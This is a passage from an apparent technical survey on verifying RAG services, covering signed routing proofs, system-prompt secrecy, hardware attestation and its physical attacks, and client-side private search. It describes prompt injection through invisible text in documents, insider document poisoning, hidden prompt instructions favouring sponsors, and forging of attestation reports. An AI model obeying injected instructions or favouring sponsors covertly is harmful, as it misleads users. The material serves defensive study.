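If an independent company runs the model, its signature can replace the proof of inference. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VERIROUTER*, use this for routers that choose a model for each request and add text to the prompt. The client gets three pieces of evidence:

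- a proof that the chosen model was among those that a search of the router's committed index allows for this request
- a proof that the final prompt contains all the client's messages, unchanged and in order, and that everything the router added comes from committed collections of approved text
- a signature from the model company on the request it received and the answer it gave

The second proof and the signature refer to the same commitment to the final prompt, so the router can't give a proof about one prompt and send another. The client never sees the prompt or the approved text.

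Proving the choice of model took 21.9 seconds on average, and proving the prompt took 4.2 seconds. The router can do most of this work while the model generates its response, so the proofs added only 4.1 seconds to an average response time of 28.7 seconds. If the client kept the same model for the whole conversation, one proof of that choice covered every turn, and the average delay per turn was about a tenth of a second. The model company took 4 milliseconds to produce the signature.

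This is the most practical of the methods for proving how a prompt was built, but the proof is too permissive for RAG. Yao and colleagues let the approved text include retrieved passages, and the router can add any or none of them. In the fund example, the operator could leave out A and insert the brochure, as long as the brochure was in the approved collection. To prevent this, the proof would also have to show that the added passages are the ones the search returned. Yao and colleagues already prove a search of an HNSW graph to choose the model, so they have most of what this would require.

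The signature is useful only if the model company is honest and doesn't collude with the operator. Liu and colleagues found no major provider that signs its responses in this way.

### Secret and published system prompts

An operator can keep its system prompt secret and still prove that every user gets the same one. It publishes a single commitment to the prompt and proves that each answer was generated with that prompt. In VeriRouter, the approved text can include several system prompts, so the operator could use one for wealthy customers and another for everyone else. A single fixed template would prevent this. But a shared prompt could still treat users differently, for example through an instruction that applies only to customers with more than $100,000 to invest.

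The operator can also prove that a secret prompt meets a stated condition, such as containing none of the fund names on a public list. Such conditions are easy to evade. Without naming a fund, the operator could instruct the model to prefer "funds with a dedicated service team", which might describe only the sponsor's funds.

No condition on a prompt's wording can establish that the prompt is harmless, because its effect depends on how the model responds. In the flight experiment by Wu and colleagues, the prompt did not mention wealth, but the models recommended the sponsored flight more often to users who seemed well off.

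Tests can measure a prompt's effect on particular questions, and a proof can then show that users get the prompt and model that the testers examined. Infobae reports that Anthropic suggests outside evaluators could similarly use FlashProve to confirm that the model they tested is the one on offer. The operator could also prove the answers to the test questions without revealing the prompt. If each proof cost as much and took as long as one of Sable's, 1,000 test questions would cost about $64 and take 26 hours on one graphics processor. The results would be weak evidence of the prompt's effect on questions outside the test.

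Yao and colleagues rely on an independent auditor to read the secret text and approve it. An auditor would recognise an obvious instruction to favour a sponsor, but users would have to trust the auditor's competence and independence.

If the operator publishes the prompt, anyone can read it, test it and object to it. Users could see Grok's prompt, which is how they found its instruction to ignore criticism of Musk and Trump. Publication also simplifies the proof, because a client who receives the retrieved passages can build the whole prompt herself and then needs only evidence of which model answered. She still needs that evidence because the published prompt may differ from the one in use. xAI's public copy of Grok's prompt was missing a line that was in use, so a proof tied to the public copy would have failed.

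Operators have reasons to keep prompts secret. Competitors could copy a prompt that took months to refine. People who want to misuse the service could look for gaps in its safety rules. Website owners could tailor their pages to the prompt's instructions for choosing sources, as they already tailor them to search engines. A prompt may also contain a business customer's confidential information. Yao and colleagues and Song both treat prompt secrecy as a requirement for a practical system.

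These reasons for secrecy are stronger for some parts of a prompt than for others. Rules on detecting fraud may need to be secret, but instructions on which sources or products to favour are the ones users most need to see. Prompts can also leak, since users can sometimes get a model to repeat its instructions. xAI and Anthropic already publish many of their prompts, which suggests that the commercial harm from disclosure is tolerable, at least for general chatbots.

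An operator could publish the instructions about sources and sponsors and keep only the security rules secret. However, the operator could use the secret part to tell the model to ignore the public instructions, so the client would again depend on an auditor who had read the secret part.

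## Running the pipeline inside protected hardware

An operator can put the whole RAG pipeline, from the search to the language model, inside protected hardware and cover it with one attestation. On recent GPUs, this slows a well-tuned model by about 1% to 3%. The hardware can also keep the user's question secret from the operator, which V3DB and Atlas do not. The main weakness is that the operator may own the machine and be able to open it. Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly broken the protection with cheap devices fitted inside a server, and Intel and AMD both treat such attacks as out of scope.

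### The case for protected hardware

Protected hardware can run ordinary software, so one attestation can replace the separate, linked proofs for each step. The operator keeps its HNSW index, neural reranker and floating-point model, and the program passes data between steps in memory the operator can't reach. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of defences, lists protected hardware as suitable for every stage.

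In the fund example, suppose the program puts the three best passages into the prompt. The operator would have to change the program to drop passage A after the search, raise the brochure's score or soften the finished answer. That would change the program's hash, and the client would notice. If the cache were in protected memory, an employee would also have to change the program to tamper with the passages in it. The protection applies to every answer, so users don't have to challenge anything.

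The client can also encrypt the question so that only the protected program can decrypt it. The operator then learns when the question arrived and roughly how long it was, but not that the customer was worried about fees. Unlike encrypted search, this keeps the question secret even while the model processes it. An operator that can't read the questions can't apply a sponsor's bonus only to the profitable ones, unless the program contains a rule for doing so.

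In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) concluded that protected hardware was the only practical way to protect a running language model. The main alternative they considered was computing on encrypted data, which can be up to 10,000 times slower and doesn't establish that the result is correct. Their comparison did not include zero-knowledge proofs of inference.

### Attestation, step by step

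Suppose the investment service publishes its program's source code and runs the program on a server with an Intel processor and Nvidia GPUs. A customer's app would check the server as follows.

1. **Measured start.** As the server loads each piece of software, the hardware hashes it into a running measurement. In simplified form, starting from a fixed value m₀:

   m₁ = H(m₀, firmware)
   m₂ = H(m₁, operating system)
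   m₃ = H(m₂, RAG program)

   A change to any of the three pieces changes m₃.

2. **Signed report.** The app sends the server a random number. The hardware signs a report that contains m₃, the random number and a public key that the program has just created. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old report. The app also checks a separate report from the GPU.

3. **Comparison with the published build.** The app needs to know what m₃ should be. If the build is reproducible, anyone who compiles the published source code gets an identical file and therefore the same hash. Otherwise, the app can confirm that the server is running a particular file, but not that the file came from the code that reviewers read.

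4. **Key release.** If the measurement matches, the app encrypts the question with the program's public key. A publisher of licensed documents or the developer of a closed model can make the same check before releasing the keys to its own data. An altered program would start normally but receive nothing it could read.

The amount of software this measurement covers varies. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while its newer TDX protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Chrapek and colleagues found TDX much easier to use for complex workloads. A RAG service with a database, a search engine and a model server would probably use TDX for that reason, but the client then has to trust the entire operating system as well.

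The report includes the program's key so that the app can be sure it is talking to the program it checked, but this is hard to guarantee. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker could redirect an attested connection so that the client checks a genuine server and then unknowingly sends its data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The affected systems included Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp.

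The customer also needs to run the check with software that the operator doesn't control. If she uses the service through its website, the operator supplies the page that performs the check, and could supply one that always reports success.

### Existing designs and their costs

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much hardware protection slows Nvidia's B200 GPUs. They ran each test on the same server with the protection on and off. With it on, a model with 229 billion parameters produced text about 1.5% more slowly on four GPUs and about 3% more slowly on eight. The GPUs calculated just as fast, and the delay came from encrypting the data and commands sent between the processor and the GPUs and between GPUs.

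Untuned software slowed down much more. On a single GPU, the standard version of SGLang, a popular program for serving models, lost 35% to 39% of its speed. Patches reduced the loss to under 1%, but most serving software did not yet include them.

RAG is also a harder case than those behind the headline figures, because its prompts are long and its answers are often short. With a 1,024-token prompt on eight GPUs, the protection added 14.4% overhead for answers of 256 tokens, compared with about 3% for answers of 2,048. In another test with 256-token answers, the overhead for the same model on four GPUs rose from 9.0% to 14.5% as the prompt grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. For a second model, divided among its GPUs so that they exchanged less data, the overhead fell from 11.1% to 1.9%. A RAG operator can therefore keep the overhead low, but it has to plan for long prompts. Both researchers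 work at the company Confidential.ai. They measured only speed, not whether the protection holds.

On the older H100, Chrapek and colleagues measured a loss of 4% to 8% with a small model on a single GPU. The loss shrank as prompts grew longer, and *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the H200. The H100 leaves its own memory and the links between GPUs unencrypted. Nvidia changed this in the B200's generation.

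Chrapek and colleagues also ran what they call an entire RAG pipeline inside Intel TDX and found that it was 6% to 7% slower. The test they describe covered keyword search, keyword search with a neural reranker, and embedding search, all with the document database inside TDX. It did not include generating an answer, which they measured separately. Intel provided hardware and advice for the study. *PRAG* (2026) lists Fortify, a system built specifically for RAG that runs retrieval inside protected hardware.

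Keeping a large index entirely in protected memory is expensive, so operators often store it on solid-state drives, which are outside the protection. Encryption hides what is on the drive, but the operator can still see which blocks the program reads. In keyword search, one attack used such patterns and roughly ten known queries to recover about 85% of queries. A RAG operator would have an advantage because it usually knows the whole collection.

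*Onyx* (Rathee, Watson and colleagues, 2026) hides these patterns with oblivious RAM, which stores data so that reads reveal nothing about which item was requested. Onyx keeps encrypted blocks in a tree of buckets and assigns each block a random path through the tree. To read a block, it fetches one block from every bucket on the path, all but one of them decoys, and then assigns the requested block a new random path. A second read of the same block therefore looks unrelated to the first. Onyx also fixes the number of reads in advance, so easy and hard questions look the same. Its privacy guarantee holds even if the operator knows the entire index.

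Each useful read now requires many others, so Onyx reduces the amount of data that a search needs:

1. It moves through a graph of embeddings, estimating distances from heavily compressed copies in protected memory.
2. It discards most of the candidates using more precise copies, which it read from the drive along with the graph's links.
3. It fetches the full embeddings only for the remaining candidates and ranks them by exact distance.

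Onyx answered about 70 queries a second on a 64 GB index of 20 million embeddings, using one virtual processor core and 4 GB of memory. Each search took 12 milliseconds and found 90% of the ten true nearest neighbours. An earlier private search system, Compass, took about 160 milliseconds inside protected hardware and needed more processors and drives.

Onyx covers only the vector search. The program still has to fetch the text of the selected passages, and if it uses ordinary reads, the operator can see which passages they are. Rathee and colleagues also assume that nobody physically attacks the processor or forges its attestation.

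Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, shows how clients can reject software that the public can't inspect. When a request needs a larger model than an iPhone can run, the phone sends it to Apple's servers, which use Apple's own chips. Apple records the measurement of each software release in a public transparency log and publishes the software for researchers to examine. The phone encrypts its request only for servers whose attested measurement is in the log, so Apple can't secretly run a special build for one customer. Requests also pass through another company's relay, which hides the user's network address.

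A RAG service could adopt the same rule, although Apple did not build the system to search an operator's documents. Apple's users still depend heavily on Apple, which makes the phone, the server chips and the software on both.

| Design | Stages covered | Reported cost | Left outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected B200 GPUs | Generation, and any embedding model or reranker on the GPUs | About 1–3% when tuned, up to about 15% with short answers | Storage and the choice of documents |
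| Search in Intel TDX | Search, reranking and the document database | 6–7% | Prompt construction and generation |
| Onyx | Vector search | 12 ms per search on a 64 GB index | Embedding the question, fetching the passages and all later steps |
| Private Cloud Compute | Generation and the server software around it | – | Search of an operator's collection |

An operator could combine these designs by running the search and prompt construction in a TDX virtual machine connected to protected GPUs. None of the tests above measured such a service from question to answer.

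### When the operator can open the server

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that used a small circuit board fitted between a server's processor and its memory. In one, Battering RAM, researchers built the board for $50 and used it to break both Intel SGX and SEV-SNP, AMD's protection for virtual machines, according to SecurityWeek. Intel acknowledges that Battering RAM let the researchers read and change memory that SGX protects, and that both this attack and a second one, WireTap, could expose SGX's attestation keys.

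TEE.fail, from the same team, extended WireTap to newer Intel and AMD servers that October. With stolen attestation keys, the researchers could run GPU work outside the protection and still pass Nvidia's attestation.

A stolen attestation key affects more than the server it came from, because whoever holds it can sign a report about any program. An operator could open one server in its own office, extract the key, and then run a doctored RAG program on ordinary machines. Customers' checks would still succeed, at least until the manufacturer revoked the key.

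The manufacturers don't dispute the attacks, but they don't consider them flaws in their products. Intel said it would not issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security vulnerability, for WireTap or Battering RAM. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel took the same position on the later attack. AMD, in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), wrote that it planned no fix because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. Intel does offer a memory-integrity mode on its recent server processors, which gives additional protection against attacks like Battering RAM, and platform certificates, which an owner can use to show which machines it controls.

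In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) described a further attack in *DDRop*, using a board that takes minutes to install and works at the memory's full speed. On Intel TDX, they could forge attestation reports and put a protected virtual machine into debug mode. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the board costs under $200 and that the attack has a more limited effect on AMD. The attacker also needs control of the server's software, which an operator that runs its own servers already has. Intel and AMD again said the attack was outside their threat models. A simple software patch isn't feasible.

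Some attacks use only software and don't require opening the server. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes one that ETH Zurich researchers disclosed in April 2026. It let a malicious cloud host read and change the memory of protected AMD virtual machines and forge their attestation reports. AMD treated this as a vulnerability and released firmware updates, so clients can protect themselves by refusing servers that lack them.

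No comparable fix is expected soon for the physical attacks. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that waiting for manufacturers to change the hardware is unrealistic. One reason it gives is that Intel, partly to improve performance, discontinued an older version of SGX that resisted some of these attacks. The paper recommends that organisations vouch for their machines, because a server in a guarded data centre is harder to tamper with.

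For a RAG service, the value of attestation therefore depends on who has physical control of the machine. If the investment service rents protected servers from a large cloud company, it can't easily fit a circuit board to them, and the cloud company has little reason to help it deceive customers. The app must check that the report came from one of the cloud company's machines, because otherwise the operator could use a key from a server of its own. A company such as Google, which owns its data centres, can't offer its users this separation between the service's operator and the machine's owner.

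Attestation still has some value when the operator owns the server. It can stop a dishonest employee who has no access to the server room. It also makes cheating harder to excuse, because an operator who could otherwise reduce the search budget and call it tuning would need a physical attack, such as fitting a circuit board under the memory, which is clearly deliberate.

### What the measurement leaves out

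Even if the hardware were perfect, attestation would establish only which program was running. The program could correctly search a collection from which the operator had removed passage A. It could also read its settings from an ordinary file after the measured start. If that file sets the sponsor's bonus, the operator can change the bonus from 0 to 0.10 without affecting m₃. The same applies to the search budget, the number of passages and the name of the model.

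The operator can also get a protected program to load an old snapshot of its data. When the program restarts, it must read its data from the operator's drive, and an encrypted index from last month decrypts as well as today's. Rathee and colleagues assume that a separate mechanism, such as a counter that can only increase, prevents this. A RAG program could instead look up the latest snapshot in a transparency log and refuse to use an older one. The program would have to make that check itself, because an operator that controls the network could give it an old copy of the log.

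A matching measurement also gives clients little assurance if nobody has reviewed the program. The published source code could contain a line that adds 0.10 to the score of every document from a list of sponsors, and the attestation would still succeed. Finding such a line takes a lot of work when the measurement covers an operating system, a database and a model server. Every update also produces a new measurement. If the service updates its software each week, reviewers have to check each new build, or clients have to accept builds that nobody has checked.

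### A service with a hidden system prompt

Suppose the investment service wants to keep its system prompt secret. It publishes the program, reviewers approve it, and the program loads the prompt from an encrypted file at startup. The hardware measures the program but not the file. The operator can therefore load a neutral prompt while a regulator is testing the service, then restart it with one that tells the model to play down fees, and both attestations will show the same m₃.

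To prevent this, the program can hash everything it loads before it accepts a question and include the result in the attestation report:

d = H(h_prompt, h_settings, h_model, root)

Here, root is the Merkle root of the snapshot, and h_prompt includes a random number to keep the prompt secret. The app compares m₃ and d with values in a transparency log. For SGX, Gramine, the tool Chrapek and colleagues used, already works from a list of the files that a program may trust. In TDX, operators have to set up more of these protections themselves.

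The program must also refuse to load anything else later, and the operator must not be able to give it information about the customer, such as an account balance, that would let it treat customers differently even with a fixed prompt.

With this arrangement, the unauthorised change to Grok's prompt in May 2025 would have produced a new value of d, and users' apps would have refused to send questions until xAI logged that value. The employee who made the change might have been able to log it, but outsiders would then have seen that the prompt had changed at 3:15 in the morning, even if they couldn't read the new prompt.

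Every customer now gets the same prompt, but none can read it. An auditor could read it and sign its hash, and the program could reject any prompt without that signature. The auditor could also test the prompt's effect by sending questions to the attested service at almost normal speed, without waiting for a proof of each answer. Because the questions arrive encrypted, the operator can't recognise the auditor's list and treat it differently. The results apply to customers as long as d stays the same. If the operator changes one word of the prompt or adds one document to the collection, the auditor has to decide whether to test again.

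## Moving retrieval and prompt construction to the user's side

An operator that doesn't write the prompt can't hide an instruction in it. Users can take over a RAG pipeline in stages, from building the prompt to running everything on their own computers, and each stage removes some manipulations without a proof. One design lets a user search her own encrypted index in about a second, even if she doesn't trust the company that stores it. Missing documents are the hardest problem to fix, because even a fully local system can't find a passage that nobody put in its collection. Users also have to accept weaker models, smaller collections or more work.

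### The case for taking control from the operator

A complete proof of one answer covers six steps, from embedding the question to running the model. If the client's software embeds the question, reranks the passages and builds the prompt, the operator doesn't have to prove those steps. If another company also runs the model, the operator only has to prove the search and the text of each result. The fastest search proofs take far less time than proofs of a model's answer.

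The approach also avoids some weaknesses of the alternatives. When the user writes the prompt, there is no secret system prompt for an auditor to read, and a stolen attestation key is useless for attacking a step that the operator doesn't run. Refusals also matter less, because a user who only buys passages from a company can switch to another search service and keep her prompt and her model.

The main objection is that the user must still trust the client's developer, who could add a bonus for the fund manager's brochure just as the operator could. But the software runs on her own machine, so researchers can inspect it, and if everyone installs the same version, the developer can't easily single out one customer. She gains little, however, if the operator supplies the software.

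### The client builds the prompt

The smallest change is for the operator to keep the collection and the search but return passages instead of an answer. The user's software adds its own instructions to the passages and sends the prompt to a model the user chooses. In the fund example, the operator can no longer tell the model to play down fees. It also cannot soften the finished answer or cite a source that the model never read.

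The client can also reduce the effect of the brochure's bonus by asking for 20 passages instead of three. C, the worked example of long-run costs, is then returned despite the bonus, and the client can recompute the scores and move it back to third. To hide C, the operator would have to leave it out of the 20 passages entirely. The operator can still delete A, the independent comparison, or change the fund's fee from 1.4% to 0.4%.

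The operator can also write an instruction into a passage, and the model may obey it. The user's software can look for this text because, unlike a secret system prompt, it reaches her machine. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) cites an attack that hid invisible text in ordinary document files and succeeded 74.4% of the time across five RAG frameworks. Patil's design removes invisible characters and hidden layers from each document, and a client could do the same.

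If the model company signed its answers, a client that reaches the model through a router could detect tampering, such as the altered commands that Liu and colleagues found. For RAG, the signature has to cover the prompt as well as the answer. Otherwise, a router could delete a retrieved document from the prompt and return an answer to the shortened prompt with a valid signature.

A signature doesn't prevent the model company from weakening its own answers. If Claude Fable 5 had weakened an answer under its original policy, Anthropic's signature on that answer would still have been valid. The user would have had lasting evidence of what Anthropic sent her, but no sign that the model could have given a better answer.

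### Signed sources and quotation checks

Publishers can protect their text by signing it. In Patil's RAGShield, each document carries a signature over its hash, its source and a timestamp. The operator checks these signatures when it adds documents, so a dishonest operator could skip the check. The client therefore needs to check the signatures on the passages she receives. Patil estimates that checking each signature takes about a tenth of a millisecond.

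A publisher normally signs a whole document, so a client who receives only a passage cannot check the signature. The publisher can instead split the document into passages, build a Merkle tree over them and sign the root, which lets the client verify each passage separately. If the tree also records the order of the passages, the client can ask for the next one, which might contain, for example, a fund's performance fee.

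*TrustRAG* (Liu, Che and Li, 2026) describes an earlier protocol, Proof-Carrying Answers, which attaches a signature and a Merkle proof to every passage. The protocol accepts a claim only if all the passages that support it pass the check, and otherwise omits it.

The client can also have the model give an exact quotation for each factual claim. Her software then searches the signed text for those words and finds no match if the model invented the quotation or altered a fee in it. But the software can't tell whether the claim follows from the quotation. The model could quote the 1.4% fee correctly and still call it "within the normal range for a specialist fund".

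In the fund example, signatures would expose a changed number or a false date, but not the removal of A. The brochure would also pass, because the fund's manager wrote it. An operator that publishes its own documents can sign them regardless of what they contain.

Patil's tests show the same limit. Signature checks alone blocked every unsigned or forged document. But the attack succeeded 8.0% of the time when an insider had a valid key, the same as with no defence. It succeeded 11.0% of the time when the insider also knew how the defences worked. Comparing new documents with trusted ones already in the collection cut both figures to zero, but the attack succeeded 17.5% of the time when an insider replaced an existing document. The tests used only 500 passages and simulated the signatures.

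The comparison also depends on a mostly clean collection. When 5% of the documents were already false, attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time. An operator that chose every document could do much more damage, so a client making this comparison needs some trusted documents from another source.

### An index that the user owns

In the next stage, the user owns the documents and the index and rents only storage. *Compass* (Zhu, Patel and colleagues, 2025) stores an encrypted HNSW graph on an untrusted server. The client runs the search and uses oblivious RAM to hide which parts of the graph it reads. Onyx uses the same technique inside protected hardware.

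An ordinary HNSW search would be slow over a network. On SIFT1M, it takes 36 steps and visits more than 1,000 nodes. Compass reduces the traffic as follows:

1. The client keeps a compressed copy of every embedding, which takes up 1% to 3% of the original size.
2. At each node, she uses these copies to estimate which neighbours are closest to the question, and requests only those.
3. She explores several promising nodes at once, so that the search needs fewer round trips.
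4. She computes exact distances from the full embeddings that arrive and chooses where to go next.
5. After she has her results, her software writes the blocks it fetched back to the server in new random positions.

The client also keeps the root of a Merkle tree over everything on the server and checks each reply against it. If the server alters an embedding or removes a link to A, its reply fails the check. The root changes whenever the client writes to the server, so a reply from an old copy of the data fails too. The user doesn't need a zero-knowledge proof, because she runs the search herself and the index is her own, so it doesn't have to be hidden from her.

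Zhu and colleagues measured delays of about 0.6 to 1.3 seconds for Compass on four test sets, over a simulated network with 80-millisecond round trips. The largest set was MS MARCO, with embeddings of 768 numbers. Compass scored 0.35 on that set and an ordinary HNSW search scored 0.36, on a measure of how high the first relevant passage ranks.

These delays are much shorter than those of an earlier version of Compass, which took 13 seconds to search MS MARCO over a similar network. That version needed 334 MB of memory on the client and transferred 562 MB per search. Checking the integrity of the replies added only about 2 MB. Each search also needed 8 to 16 round trips, which would add up for software that runs many searches to answer one question.

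*BiSON* (Das, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) reports searches of a billion embeddings and delays up to 23.5 times shorter than those of Compass. These gains concern speed and secrecy, so a user who also wants to detect altered replies needs a check like the one in Compass.

With a design like Compass, the storage company can't add a bonus to the brochure's score or quietly drop A, but it can still refuse to reply or delete everything. The user also has to get A into the index. Zhu and colleagues designed Compass for people who search their own files, not for sharing a large collection. If the investment service sold customers a ready-made collection, it could leave A out before the sale, although a customer who found A elsewhere could add it herself.

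Encrypted storage protects the user from the operator only if the operator doesn't also run the search. *Provably Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhou, Feng and Yang, 2025) describes SAG, a system that encrypts a user's passages and embeddings before storing them. In one version, each passage contains the key to the next. When the user asks a question, the server recovers the first key, decrypts the whole chain, adds a set of public documents and runs an ordinary search.

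SAG's security proof assumes that an attacker sees only the stored data and that protected hardware guards the keys. The encryption therefore protects against other users and a thief who copies the disk, but not against an operator that controls the running search. Such an operator could still add its bonus to the brochure. It could also edit the public documents, because the administrator holds the key that generates their integrity tags.

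### Everything on the user's own computer

In the last stage, the user keeps the documents, the index, the search software and an open model on her own machine. Storage is manageable for fairly large collections, since the uncompressed embeddings for all of MS MARCO take about 25 GB. Nobody else sees her question, so others can't use it to tailor the answer to her wealth or identify her as a journalist.

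The embedding model and the language model may still be biased, but their developers can't change the copies on her machine, and testers can examine the same files. Her collection also goes out of date. If the fund raised its fee last month, her software has to download the new fee sheet, and whoever supplies the updates could leave it out.

| Manipulation | Client builds the prompt | Publishers also sign | User owns the index | Everything is local |
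|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out A | Operator can do it | Operator can do it | Whoever assembled the collection can do it | Whoever assembled the collection can do it |
| Changing 1.4% to 0.4% | Operator can do it | Client detects it | Client detects changes made in storage | Only possible before download, unless the publisher signed |
| Adding a bonus for the brochure | Harder if the client requests extra passages | Harder if the client requests extra passages | Storage company can't do it | No operator to do it |
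| Hiding an instruction about fees | Model company can do it | Model company can do it | Model company can do it, unless the model is local | No operator to do it |
| Using a weaker model | Model company can do it | Model company can do it | Model company can do it, unless the model is local | User knows which file she runs |

### Hiding the question

A user who can't own the collection can still hide her question from the company that searches it. Sending only an embedding isn't enough, because an embedding can also reveal sensitive information (*PIR-RAG*, 2025). Tiptoe, a search engine that Dauterman, Corrigan-Gibbs and Zeldovich helped build, uses linearly homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add encrypted numbers, or multiply them by numbers it knows, without being able to read them.

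Suppose the question's embedding is (2, 3) and the client encrypts both numbers. Passage A has the embedding (4, 1), and the brochure has (1, 2). The server multiplies and adds, then returns two encrypted scores, which only the client can read:

A: 4 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 11
Brochure: 1 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 8

Tiptoe's servers do the same calculations whatever the question is, so their work reveals nothing about it. On 45 servers, Tiptoe searched 360 million web pages in 2.7 seconds. Each search used 145 core-seconds of computing and 56.9 MiB of traffic, and about three quarters of that traffic was sent before the user typed anything. Tiptoe handles general questions better than searches for an exact phrase, such as a fund's registration number.

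As with questions encrypted for protected hardware, the operator can't single out profitable questions or a regulator's test list. But it can add 5 to the brochure's encrypted score without knowing the score. The client then decrypts the result as 13 and ranks the brochure first. The operator can also delete A, or give the brochure a false embedding close to typical questions about fees. These changes affect everyone who asks a similar question, including the regulator, so they are easier to find by testing. However, the reply contains no proof that the result is correct.

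Pacmann, by Zhou, Shi and Fanti, moves scoring from the server to the client. The client runs a graph search and privately fetches the part of the graph it needs at each step. Because the server doesn't compute the scores, it can't add a bonus to them, but the client still needs a way to check that the pieces of the graph are genuine.

Private information retrieval (PIR) lets a user fetch an item without revealing which one. Some of the fastest methods assume an honest server. *Can Verifiable PIR Match the Online Efficiency of SimplePIR?* (2026) notes that early verification methods showed only that a reply came from some database, so the server could switch databases between queries. Newer methods check replies against a short value that the server fixed in advance. *Publicly Verifiable Private Information Retrieval Protocols Based on Function Secret Sharing* (2025) explains that some of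 these methods also let an outside auditor check the reply.

Checking the server's reply can reveal what the client asked for. In a selective-failure attack, the server corrupts only one record, say the one for A. If the client reports an error, the server learns that the client wanted A. *Information-Theoretic Authenticated PIR* (2026) distinguishes methods that resist this attack from weaker ones that only detect the false reply.

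Other services hide who is asking. In *Scalable Private Search with Wally* (2024), each client adds a few fake queries and sends everything through an anonymous network at random times. With 3.2 million entries, Wally handled 7 to 28 times as many queries per second as Tiptoe, but it needs many active users to be this efficient. Tinfoil (2026), which runs AI conversations inside protected hardware, relies on an independent company for web searches. It warns that if both companies were legally compelled to cooperate, they could use the timing of searches to link them to particular users, and that its user base is still small enough to make this possible.

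### Two servers that must not collude

VeriANN, by Hui and colleagues, hides the question and the collection, and lets the client verify the result. It needs two servers run by parties that don't collude. Its index sorts embeddings into buckets with locality-sensitive hashing, which tends to put similar embeddings in the same bucket.

A client can retrieve a bucket from two servers without revealing to either one which bucket she wants. In a simplified version, four buckets contain the numbers 5, 9, 6 and 2, and the client wants the third. She asks the first server for the sum of a random selection, buckets 1 and 4, and the second for the sum of buckets 1, 3 and 4. The replies are 7 and 13, so bucket 3 contains the difference, 6. Each server receives only a random-looking selection, but if the servers combined their requests, they could identify bucket 3 as the only difference. VeriANN uses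 distributed point functions, which compress such requests to a few kilobytes.

The buckets in VeriANN are encrypted, and the servers process them together in an authenticated garbled circuit. This is a joint computation in which neither server sees the data and either one's cheating becomes detectable. It has four steps:

1. It decrypts the buckets that match the question.
2. It recomputes the Merkle root of the index from them.
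3. It counts how often each item appears in the buckets.
4. It returns the k items that appear most often.

Counting avoids having to compute distances inside the circuit. The client only has to compare one hash with the published root. The design also resists selective-failure attacks. Hui and colleagues report delays of seconds for collections of about a million items, and say that verification adds little to query time. The servers have to prepare parts of the circuit in advance.

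In the fund example, neither server could drop A from an honestly built index or bias the search toward the brochure. The customer's question about fees would also be hidden from both. V3DB, by Qiu and colleagues, needs only one server, but that server can see the question. CoSecRAG, by Xie, Gao and colleagues (2026), also uses two servers to hide both the question and the collection, and it computes similarity more efficiently.

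The second server is the weak point because an investment service that chooses and pays the company running it could also persuade that company to cooperate. Zhu and colleagues rejected this model for Compass because independent parties are hard to find and an attacker could break into both servers.

### Comparing services and certifying documents

The user can also send her question to several ordinary search services and combine the results. The combined list will include A unless every service has removed it. If three services each had an independent 30% chance of omitting A, all three would omit it only 2.7% of the time. But a fund manager could pay all three to omit it, and services that rely on the same web index may be missing the same pages.

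A user can send her question to several retrieval services and compare the lists of passages they return. If the documents are signed, one honest service is enough to supply a passage that the others leave out, because she can check that the passage is genuine. If she compares finished answers instead, she has to decide which one to believe, and a majority vote works only if most of the services are honest. Honest services that use approximate search can also return different passages, so a difference between the lists doesn't prove cheating. Each additional service also sees her question, unless she hides it.

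TrustRAG distributes trust across a committee of registered experts, who give each document secret scores from 0 to 10 before anyone searches for it. A zero-knowledge proof shows that each score came from a registered expert, lies in the allowed range and isn't a second vote. Several computers then add up the scores without revealing the individual values, and a blockchain records the result. If five experts gave a document scores of 8, 9, 9, 7 and 7, its credibility would be 40 out of 50, or 0.8.

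The search service ranks each candidate by a weighted sum of its similarity s and its credibility w:

score = αs + βw

The client can repeat this calculation, so she would notice a secret bonus for the brochure. But the service chooses the candidates for the calculation after seeing the question, so it could leave out A before the ranking begins. The check for missing material covers only whole blockchains that the service and the client agreed to use, not the individual documents within them.

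The prototype has four committee computers, any three of which can combine their pieces of the secret scores. Liu, Che and Li assume that the number of corrupt members stays below the threshold in each group, both for experts and for committee computers. They state that a high score shows that experts approve of a document, not that the document is true. On a laptop, creating the proof for each vote took 0.9 to 1.6 seconds with the faster of two methods, and adding up the votes took about 1.1 seconds. This work happens when experts score a document, so it doesn't delay searches.

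### What the user gives up

Local models are usually smaller than those in data centres. The 229-billion-parameter model from the tests of protected hardware would need about 115 GB of memory even at half a byte per parameter, while an 8-billion-parameter model would need 4 GB. A small model may be able to find a fee in a fee sheet, but it is more likely to make mistakes when passages conflict. Fasolino's tests showed that false passages can easily mislead a model of that size. A user can keep the search local and rent a larger model, but the company that runs the model then sees her question and the passages.

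Licensed collections are a harder problem. A publisher that sells access to its documents won't let every customer download them all, and a customer doesn't want to pay for a document before she knows whether it is useful. Yao, Barahimi and Ravi (2026), in *Fairly Compensated Distributed Information Retrieval and Augmentation for AI Agents*, propose a way for a customer's software to compare documents before buying them:

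1. The software sends the question to several providers. Each encrypts its best document so that it and the customer can decrypt it only together.
2. The software computes a relevance score and a hash from the encrypted document. Both sides then decrypt only these, after the provider has checked that they don't reveal its text.
3. The software chooses the document with the best score. Its provider sends a newly encrypted copy, with a proof that a particular key will unlock the document with that hash.
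4. The software locks the payment in a blockchain contract. The provider can collect it only by revealing the key, and the customer gets a refund if it misses the deadline.

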